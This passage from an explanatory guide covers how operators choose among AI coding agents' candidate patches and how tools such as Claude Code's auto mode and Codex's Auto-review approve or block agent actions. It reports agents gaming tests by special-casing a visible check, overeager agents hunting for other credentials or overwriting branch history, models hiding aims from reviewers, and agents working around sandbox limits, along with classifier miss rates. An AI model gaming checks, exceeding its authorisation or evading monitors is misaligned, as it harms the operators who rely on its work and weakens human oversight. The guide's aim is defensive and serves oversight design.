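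Operators rarely know which kind of task they have. If half the shop's tasks are of each kind, generating 16 candidates per task instead of one lowers the share of correct patches among those it gets back from 58% to 48%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same pattern on short programming problems. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so the later attempts went to hard problems, where wrong solutions were more likely to pass.

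Better tests raise the limit. If the shop's tests passed 10% of wrong candidates instead of 20%, a passing candidate on the easier task would be correct 86% of the time.

If a selector picks at random among the candidates that pass, generating more after the first pass doesn't improve its choice, so it can stop there. On the easier task, with a limit of four candidates, it would need an average of 1.9 for the same 71% chance of success. In Iyengar's simulations on contest problems, stopping at the first pass cut spending by 5% to 25% with about the same success rate.

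The formula assumes independent candidates, so mistakes that the runs share make extra candidates less useful than the table suggests.

A selector can rank candidates by how many tests they pass, rather than simply passing or failing each one. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to write both patches and tests. The model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each SWE-bench Verified task. The selector dropped tests that didn't fail on the old code, then scored each patch by adding the share of failing checks it fixed to the share of passing checks it left working. This raised the model's score from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. With three patches and three tests, the selector beat a majority vote among 40 patches.

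At least one of 30 patches was correct on 73.8% of tasks, so many correct patches were still not chosen. One reason was that the generated tests had gaps. In one case, the correct tests checked two places in the code, but the generated test checked only one, so an incomplete patch could pass.

### Voting and clustering

Voting works if correct answers agree and wrong ones differ. That is plausible for arithmetic, but two correct patches rarely have the same text. AlphaCode, which DeepMind built for programming contests in 2022, compared programs' behavior rather than their text. It discarded programs that failed the example tests, ran the rest on generated inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then submitted programs from the largest groups.

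The refund candidates show how this can go wrong. If every input is a bundle return, A and B give identical refunds and form the largest group. A random pick from that group is wrong half the time, because B mishandles single mugs. Adding single-mug returns to the inputs separates B from A, but then every candidate is in its own group and no group is largest. A and D are both correct, but they are in separate groups because they give the spare cent to different mugs.

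Voting on the text of patches is weaker still. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected SWE-bench Verified patches from six coding systems. Choosing the exact patch that the most systems had produced solved 384 of the 500 bugs, slightly fewer than the 388 expected from picking at random. Choosing the patch whose text was most similar to that of the others solved 403.

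A majority vote also misses correct answers that are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports many maths problems on which only a small share of 10,000 samples were correct. Using samples from that project, Iyengar found that a small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to 98% of problems in a standard maths test, but a majority vote chose the right answer for only about 43%.

### Trained scoring models

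A scoring model reads the task and a patch, and estimates how likely the patch is to be correct. Developers train it on earlier patches whose results they know. The selector can choose the patch with the highest score or reject every patch below a pass mark. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), for example, uses open-source scoring models to choose among 32 runs.

Iyengar studied one such model on 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With a single run per task, a pass mark of 0.5, below which patches were rejected, cut the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there were no others to use instead. The benchmark counts an empty answer and a wrong patch as equal failures, but a wrong patch in a payment service does more harm, so this result understates the value of a pass mark for the shop. With two or more runs per task, taking the patch with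 the highest score worked better than every pass mark tested.

These models can give a patch a high score because its task is easy rather than because the patch is good. In Iyengar's data, a correct patch scored higher than a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but 75% of the time when they came from the same task. The 75% figure is the relevant one because a selector only compares patches for the same task.

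### Models that compare candidates

A model can also read all the candidates together, which lets it notice important differences between them. In a second experiment, the Kimi-Dev team showed their model several of its own patches and asked it to summarise the differences and write a final patch. The model's results improved as the team included more patches.

In one example, the model received 14 attempts to fix how a testing tool finds data files. Most changed only how the tool worked out the folder. The tenth also corrected a line in another file that discarded part of the path. The model identified both changes as necessary and wrote a patch containing them. A vote would almost certainly have missed the second change, since only one attempt included it.

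The prompt template for this experiment told the model that exactly one attempt was right. An operator should leave out that statement and allow the answer "none of these". Otherwise the model has to choose one even when every attempt is wrong.

Asking a model to write a new patch instead of choosing one also adds a risk. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 396 bugs when Yang, Hu and colleagues asked it to choose from their pool of patches, but only 317 when they asked it to write a final patch from the same candidates. The new patch often couldn't be applied to the code, and on 92 bugs the new patch failed although the pool contained a correct one. Kimi-Dev's more encouraging result came from a model trained specifically to write patches.

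Asking more judges doesn't always help, because they may make the same mistake. Iyengar looked at eight judging models on a set of maths problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the extra judgments didn't help. On difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, nine judgments increased the share of correct final answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

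### Using evidence from every run

Each agent usually tests its own patch, but its tests tend to reflect its misunderstandings. In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 500 runs by Kimi-K2-Instruct. The agent wrote and ran its own tests in 440 of them, but 157 of those runs still ended with a wrong patch.

Their system, EGSS, combines the evidence from all the runs:

1. It collects every step in which an agent wrote or ran a test.
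2. An agent merges these tests into one test file and adds cases from the repository.
3. Another agent runs the file on every patch and keeps the patches that pass a large enough share of it.
4. Three different models each choose one of the remaining patches, and the majority wins.

With eight candidates, EGSS solved 72.2% of SWE-bench Verified with Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74.6% with GLM-4.6, compared with 63.2% and 65.8% for single attempts. Part of the gain came from better candidates, because EGSS also explores several options when the model's choice of tool is uncertain. An older selector reached 70.0% and 71.0% on candidates from the same search, so the new selector added 2.2 and 3.6 points.

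*Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version that uses no judging models. Eight runs of Qwen3.5-27B each produced a patch and some tests, and the selector checked every patch against the tests from all eight runs. This method solved 376 of 500 tasks. Checking each patch against only its own run's tests solved 346, barely more than the best single run (343). Tests are far more informative when they come from an agent that didn't write the patch.

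Pooling can't correct a mistake that all the runs share. If no agent thinks of trying a price other than $10.00, the combined tests won't include one, and candidate C will pass. Pooled tests can also be too narrow, like the one that rejected D for refunding the spare cent too early. EGSS reduces that problem by requiring a patch to pass only a certain share of the tests, but this also lets through a wrong patch that fails a single important test.

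### Combining parts of candidates

PatchFusion, the system that Yang, Hu and colleagues built, can return a patch that no agent wrote. It works in four steps, without running tests or calling a model:

1. It merges identical patches and counts the copies.
2. It groups patches that change the same files and use similar names.
3. It picks a representative patch from the best-supported group.
4. It rebuilds that patch from small edits that also appear in other candidates, and drops edits that no other candidate supports.

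In one example, the web framework Django was starting a database program without the settings it needed. The repair required changes in two places. All six candidates failed, but three had made the first change correctly and three had made the second. PatchFusion combined the two changes, and the result passed the official tests.

PatchFusion could work well on the refund bug. If A and B share the line that assigns the remaining money to the last mug, PatchFusion would keep that line and drop B's unsupported change to single mugs, which would produce patch A.

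PatchFusion solved 426 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one of its candidate patches was correct for 443. It solved 421 without the fourth step, which combines edits, so that step added little and most of the benefit came from choosing a good whole patch.

**Should a selector ignore test results?** Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it should, because tests are slow, agents can learn to exploit them, and PatchFusion beat a selector that used them. PatchFusion is much faster, deciding in about 3 milliseconds, while running the tests on one bug's candidates takes an estimated six and a half minutes. That delay matters little in an overnight job.

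The accuracy comparison is weaker than it looks. The rival selector ran only the old regression tests, which can't show whether a patch fixes the reported bug. It then chose among the patches that passed by using the exact-text vote, which does worse than random choice when used alone. Even so, the tests raised that vote's result from 384 to 392. On a set of 371 Java bugs, where about half of the candidates didn't compile, they raised it from 74 to 84, close to PatchFusion's 87. The study didn't combine PatchFusion with reproduction tests, which would have been a much fairer comparison.

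The candidates also came from six different systems, so their mistakes probably overlap less than if one model had written them all. The Java candidates all came from one model, as the shop's do. With two candidates, PatchFusion solved 68% of the solvable Java bugs, but with ten it solved only 58%.

The argument about exploitation is partly right, because a selector that never sees test results can't reward a patch for tampering with them. But agents that see the same visible test may cheat in the same way, and their agreement would then make the selector more likely to choose a cheating patch. If two of the shop's agents had special-cased $10.00, PatchFusion might have chosen their patch, which would have failed the hidden test of 9,901 prices. The shop should therefore test first and use agreement only to choose among the patches that pass. It should also rerun every test on any combined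 patch, because no agent has run that code.

### How much of the gap selectors close

These results are all from SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows what share of the gap between an ordinary candidate's score and a perfect selector's score each system closed.

| System and model | One candidate | With the selector | At least one correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Dev, 72B (2025) | 48.0% | 60.4% | 73.8% of tasks in 30 attempts | 48% |
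| Kozuchi Agent, Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 66.8% to 68.6% | 75.2% | 81.6% | 54% |
| EGSS, Kimi-K2-Instruct (2026) | 63.2% | 72.2% | 78.8% | 58% |
| EGSS, GLM-4.6 (2026) | 65.8% | 74.6% | 79.6% | 64% |
| PatchFusion, six systems (2026) | 77.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 69% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the selectors, because each one chose from different candidates. It does show that an operator should expect only about half to two thirds of the improvement that pass@k suggests. Developers also chose to publish these results, and the benchmark has faulty tests, so a company may well get worse results on its own code.

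### Why the highest score can be the wrong choice

A selector that takes the top-scoring candidate may choose one that scored highest only because of a flaw in the scoring. Suppose one candidate in 50 contains a trick that earns a perfect score without fixing the bug, and no patch that fixes the bug scores quite as high. The selector then has an 8% chance of returning a trick with four candidates and an 87% chance with 100. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, because enough random variation will eventually produce the trick.

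Iyengar proves more generally that, as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring one approaches the scoring model's accuracy at its highest scores, whatever its average accuracy. Developers also use reward models to score a model's answers. Stroebl and colleagues point to a related finding by Gao and colleagues (2022) that optimising too strongly for a reward model's score can make the answers' true quality worse.

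Stroebl and colleagues also explain that their result differs because their limit applies even to a simple pass-or-fail test and doesn't depend on anything exploiting a score.

The first of two good replies to the pessimistic reading is that the highest scores are sometimes very reliable. On the maths problems above, choosing the answer that a combination of scoring models rated highest gave the right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for judges that accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions, though, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking one judge once, so a team has to measure how reliable its scorer is on its own kind of task.

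The second reply is that the damage is small when there are few candidates and the tests are good. Compared with tests that never pass a wrong patch, the loss is at most the number of candidates multiplied by the rate at which wrong patches pass. With four candidates, that limit is 4 percentage points if the rate is 1%, but 80 points if it is 20%, which is too high to be reassuring.

The tests still need checking when a better model writes the code. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing solutions were more often wrong. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong solutions were more likely to pass. On one set of problems, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because the stronger model produces fewer wrong solutions. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and every correct solution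 passes. At Iyengar's rates, about 3% of the strong model's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Whenever the shop changes models, it should therefore measure again how often wrong solutions pass its tests.

It can do this with a small trial on old bugs with known correct fixes, recording whether each candidate patch was correct and whether the selector accepted it. Iyengar used trials like this to choose the number of candidates and the strictness of the selector. On SWE-bench Verified, the best plan used no pass mark with one run, a lenient one with two and a stricter one with four or more. Choosing from trials came within 0.33 points of the best plan in hindsight, while a fixed pass mark of 0.5 lost 2.62 points.

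### When to return nothing

Whether a selector should return its best candidate depends on how much harm a wrong patch would do. Stroebl and colleagues count a correct patch as a gain of 1, a wrong patch as a loss of C and no patch as 0. On that scale, returning a patch is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C). This threshold is 50% when C is 1 and 80% when C is 4, so the 76% from the first example isn't enough when C is 4. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was never more than five when C was 4, and it was zero when C was high enough.

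The number of passing candidates is a useful warning sign. Take the shop's two kinds of task again, in equal numbers, with the same tests and four candidates:

| Candidates that pass | Chance that a passing one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 41% |
| 2 of 4 | 57% |
| 3 of 4 | 68% |
| 4 of 4 | 73% |

A single success among several failures suggests that the model usually can't do the task. If only one of 16 candidates passes, the chance that it is correct is about 20%. An operator who sees only the winning patch and its perfect test results wouldn't know this, so the selector should always report how many candidates failed.

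The selector should return nothing and ask a person when:

- no candidate passes all the checks;
- fewer than half of the candidates pass;
- the passing candidates behave differently and the request doesn't settle which behaviour is right;
- the chosen patch fails a hidden test or other check that the selector didn't use;
- an agent reports that the task is impossible or that a test is wrong;
- a wrong patch would be expensive and nobody has measured the selector on similar tasks.

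The one-half figure in the second rule is a starting point, which the shop should adjust using its trial on old bugs. During an overnight run, "ask a person" means leaving the shared code unchanged and saving the candidates, their test results and a specific question for the morning. The agent should not keep producing candidates until one passes, because the decision is meant to go to a person.

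### Leaving the choice to a person

A person can decide things the request left open. A script can run the two patches on the same orders and look for one where the results differ, so the engineer doesn't have to start by reading both patches in full. A model can then describe the difference in a sentence or two, and the engineer should check that description against the results.

A and D refund different amounts when a customer returns two mugs from a $10.00 bundle of three. A refunds $6.66 and D refunds $6.67. Neither is a bug, and no test or vote could show which the shop prefers. The engineer chooses A because the shop doesn't want to refund more than a mug's exact share before the customer returns the whole bundle.

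People choose poorly when they have too much to read. A tired engineer given 16 long patches may choose the shortest, or the one with the most confident explanation. It helps to hide the agents' explanations at first and to show only two or three candidates that have passed the tests. The engineer should also be free to reject them all.

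## Approving or blocking risky actions during a run

The shop's engineer chose between finished patches, but an agent can do damage before it finishes one. It might delete a database or publish a password, and neither would show up in the patch. To prevent such actions, the operator can ask a person each time, write fixed rules, have a second model decide, or rely on the sandbox alone.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
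|---|---|---|
| Ask a person each time | The person knows things that nobody told the agent | People stop reading the prompts, and nobody answers at night |
| Fixed rules | The same command always gets the same answer | Rules match a command's wording, not its effect |
| Automatic reviewer | It can judge commands that nobody foresaw, at any hour | It makes mistakes and guarantees nothing |
| No check | No delay | Only the sandbox limits the damage |

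### Approval fatigue

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops to ask for permission before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. This can produce hundreds of prompts a day, and people gradually stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. But when Claude Code submits a plan for approval before changing anything, the same users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests to take a single action. Some plan rejections have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different design. Still, people seem to read a request when it contains useful information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts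 show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information, while plans and lists of changed lines give the most.

The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means running whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt had too little information for the user to decide, and a few reports had both problems.

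Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its risky actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets, without a close look. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without looking (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reports, though people seldom overstate how careless they are.

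### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

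Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone, so a tired person adds very little as a second check.

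The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Differences between the testers who got the command early and those who got it late could explain part of that drop, but approval fatigue would also produce a drop like this.

There are good reasons to doubt the 13.6% figure. Anthropic paid for the study and published it while making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An engineer whose own payment database was at risk would probably read more closely. The 89% may also be too high, because the commands were clearly dangerous and real ones are often ambiguous. I would be surprised if these factors explained the whole gap between 14% and 89%,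 but the gap is probably smaller on real work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, since users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

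### Fixed rules

A fixed rule allows all actions that match a pattern, blocks them, or requires a person to approve them. The shop could block all commands that begin with `git push`, which sends changes to the shared repository. In Claude Code, a blocking rule applies in every mode, including the one that skips the other checks, and the automatic reviewer can't override it.

The rule only matches text, so a push that the agent writes slightly differently would get through. For a firmer check, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the whole command. Many sensible rules don't fit a pattern at all. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared Claude Code's built-in rules with the security instructions that people write in CLAUDE.md, its equivalent of AGENTS.md. An automated count found that built-in rules could express 16.6% of the instructions, and human checks suggested that the true share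 was lower. For example, no permission pattern can express "Never commit secrets", because patterns don't inspect what a file contains.

Rules that allow commands are often too broad, because people write them to stop the approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff's Codex settings allowed every command beginning with `python`. Python can run any program, so that rule allows nearly everything. Auto mode suspends rules this broad but keeps narrow ones such as `npm test`. Commands that match a narrow rule still skip the reviewer unless the operator turns on `classifyAllShell`.

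An operator can also tell the agent "don't push". Auto mode's reviewer treats that instruction as a reason to block a push, but the harness may drop the instruction when shortening a long history. For an overnight run, it's much safer to write the rule.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. In one, a program scans web pages, files and command output for prompt injections before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

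The other layer checks what the agent does:

1. Fixed rules settle any action they match.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead without review, with some exceptions such as protected settings files.
3. For most other actions, a model called the classifier gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
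5. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the contents of CLAUDE.md. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also withholds command output and the contents of files and web pages, because those could contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as whether an agent cancelling "job abc123" found that name in a list or made it up. The classifier did worse on real cases when Anthropic included the withheld material. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

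After blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user. In March 2026 the harness ended an unattended run at that point, with nobody there to ask, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. An operator who wants the run to end there has to arrange it separately. Unattended runs in recent versions also start in manual mode unless the operator chooses another, and they refuse anything that needs approval. If the operator doesn't check the mode beforehand, the agents may spend the night unable to run the tests.

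### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published these figures in March 2026:

| Test | Error | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

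An agent takes an overeager action when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials to use.

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from actions that really happened, but the sample has only 52 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

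In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

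With a miss rate of 17%, the risk that a dangerous action gets through grows over a long run. If an agent makes five independent dangerous attempts, which is not many for an overnight run, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61%. At the ends of the confidence interval, it would be about 38% or 83%. These figures are only a rough guide, because attempts in one run are unlikely to be fully independent. A classifier that misclassifies a request once will probably do so again.

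Since March, the classifier has moved to a newer default model, and Anthropic has strengthened it after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary work. The Trajectory Labs evaluation found no successful prompt injections in auto mode, but prompt injection is a different danger from overeagerness.

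### How Codex's Auto-review works

In Codex, any action the sandbox permits runs without review. For anything else, such as contacting a blocked website or editing a file in another folder, the agent requests permission, and a second Codex agent decides in place of the user whether to grant it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

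| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| – Approved | 713 |
| – Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. Auto-review cut the interruptions to three. The proportions depend heavily on the sandbox, and a badly configured one sends far more requests to the reviewer. OpenAI advises widening the sandbox slightly for safe, routine work instead of having the reviewer approve the same request repeatedly.

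The picture shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure mistakes, OpenAI used artificial cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI says the extra misses were mostly too minor to block. On MonitoringBench, a set of whole runs, Auto-review denied at least one action in 96.1% of runs. This is an easier standard, because the denied action might not be the harmful one.

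OpenAI's reviewer scored 90.3% and Anthropic's scored 83%, but one test used synthetic cases and the other used 52 real ones, so the scores don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives command output, unlike Claude Code's classifier, and can run its own read-only checks. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. After a denial, a user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

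Trębacz and colleagues report that testers inside OpenAI found cases where Auto-review approved commands it should have denied, and the company doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. It also doesn't protect against a model that is hiding its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Catching such behavior requires monitoring the whole run.

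### When the request is unclear

Outside researchers have obtained much worse results by giving agents vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a system that also held other people's jobs. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that affected something the user had no right to change. Many of these were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17% because their tasks deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

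*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November to find out why reviewers fail. The reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (Alibaba's coding agent) approved between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could have known about it.

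The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of them attempted a forbidden action. A stronger reviewing model helped much less. It made no improvement for Codex or Qwen Code, and for Claude Code it refused to answer, which the harness counts as a block.

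These samples are small (Claude Code's has only 24 forbidden actions), and the researchers had Codex review commands inside its sandbox, which it normally doesn't do. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a busy engineer's would be. Even so, adding a sentence takes almost no effort. For the refund bug, an engineer could write, "Change only the calculation of bundle refunds and add tests for it. Don't change refunds for single mugs, edit existing tests or add packages." That might have prevented candidate B's mistake as well.

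Even with clear limits, Codex sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In one set of reviews, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and only moderately risky, but approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the harm would be small or reversible. Operators should put firm limits in rules that the reviewer can't weigh against other considerations.

### Reviewing what a command actually does

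Both products assess an action before it runs, when its effects may be unclear. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but the project's Makefile determines what it deletes, and that could include source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network off and lists the important effects, such as deleted files and attempted connections. A reviewing model reads the list and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot.

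On 682 tasks with a hidden danger, the harm rate was 19.7% when no reviewer checked the agent's actions. Five reviewers that read only text, including Claude Code's auto mode, reduced it to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper to 6.7%. In a second test, the danger was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The harm rate was 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of identical commands whose tools were safe. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier here, so the results don't measure Anthropic's own version.

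Caper adds about half a second to each approved command, on top of the reviewer's three seconds. It can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, and a program may behave differently the next time it runs. Still, the shop already has much of the infrastructure Caper needs, because its agents work in microVMs that can return to a snapshot.

### Should an automatic reviewer replace human approval?

I think an automated reviewer should replace human approval for routine actions. People who answer permission prompts all day catch very little, and many eventually turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An automated reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement, and it also works while the engineer is asleep.

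The main argument against using a model to review actions is that an inattentive person is a low standard to compare it with. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and that it can't simply replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. A person may know that a colleague still needs an old branch, while the model has only the conversation. The model's mistakes are also less varied than people's, because the same model checks a huge number of runs and one blind spot affects all of them.

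Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands in Anthropic's study. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful. This order of priority seems right to me, because a sandbox with no payment key doesn't depend on anyone's judgment to prevent a payment. The reviewer is then needed only for the access that the task requires.

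Anthropic's study tested people who were answering prompt after prompt. None of this evidence shows that people are bad at approving actions when they get two clear requests a day. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with every prompt, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the important ones. The fatigue in that simulation was an assumption, but the conclusion is hard to dispute.

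### Actions that still need a person

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the shop, the list might be:

| Action | Example | Why a person should decide |
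|---|---|---|
| Changing the live system | Putting the refund fix into service | Customers feel any mistake immediately |
| Destroying something with no backup | Deleting old order records | Nobody can undo it |
| Moving money or contacting customers | Repaying past customers their missing cent | It creates obligations for the company |
| Changing access or security | Giving an agent the payment key | It weakens the protection of later runs |
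| Sending private material outside | Sharing code with a delivery company | The shop can't get it back |
| Guessing what an instruction covers | "Clean up the old branches" | Only the person who asked knows |

The request should describe the effect as well as the command. Suppose the shop later asks an agent to repay customers who lost a cent. An engineer who sees only `python3 repay.py --live` may approve it without thinking. The engineer has something to check if the request reads "Pay one cent to each of 212 customers, $2.12 in total, from the live account. This can't be reversed." The harness should take those figures from a trial run, not from the agent's own summary.

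When nobody is available, the agent should leave the action undone, save the question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. Overnight, fixed rules should block the actions in the table, so that a reviewer's mistake can't let one through.

The refund job needs no approvals, because its agents have no legitimate reason to reach anything outside their microVMs. In Codex, the engineer can set the approval policy to `never`, which keeps the sandbox in place but prevents the agent from requesting exceptions. In Claude Code, the `dontAsk` mode refuses everything that would normally need approval, except commands the engineer has already allowed, such as the one that runs the 400 tests. An automatic reviewer would only give the agents a way to get permission they don't need.

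## Supervising runs that last for hours or days

The refund agents can't ask for exceptions, so nobody has to approve anything overnight. But an agent can work for hours without running a forbidden command and still make no useful progress, forget part of its instructions or look for a weakness in its sandbox, so the operator also needs a way to see where a run is heading and to stop it.

### Why length matters

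A longer run gives an agent more chances to do something wrong. Suppose each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including an action the engineer wouldn't want. A run of 80 steps then has an 8% chance of at least one such action, and a run of 2,000 steps has an 86% chance.

Agents also follow instructions less reliably as the history grows. *CORVUS* (2026) cites research showing that models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, and that longer prompts can worsen answers even when the model has found all the information it needs. An instruction given in the evening may therefore have little influence by 3 a.m., even if the harness hasn't dropped it while shortening the history.

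The extra hours are often unproductive too. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites Majgaonkar and colleagues (2025), who found that failed coding runs were consistently longer than successful ones. In 72% to 81% of the failed runs, the agent had already identified the file that needed changing, so it spent the additional steps repeating earlier work. A run that is far longer than usual is still worth checking, although these findings don't prove that stopping long runs early would save money, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often anyway.

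Persistence helps an agent fix a failing test, but it is dangerous when the agent is blocked by its sandbox. An agent that keeps trying all night might find a way around a restriction, which one that gives up after two attempts will rarely do.

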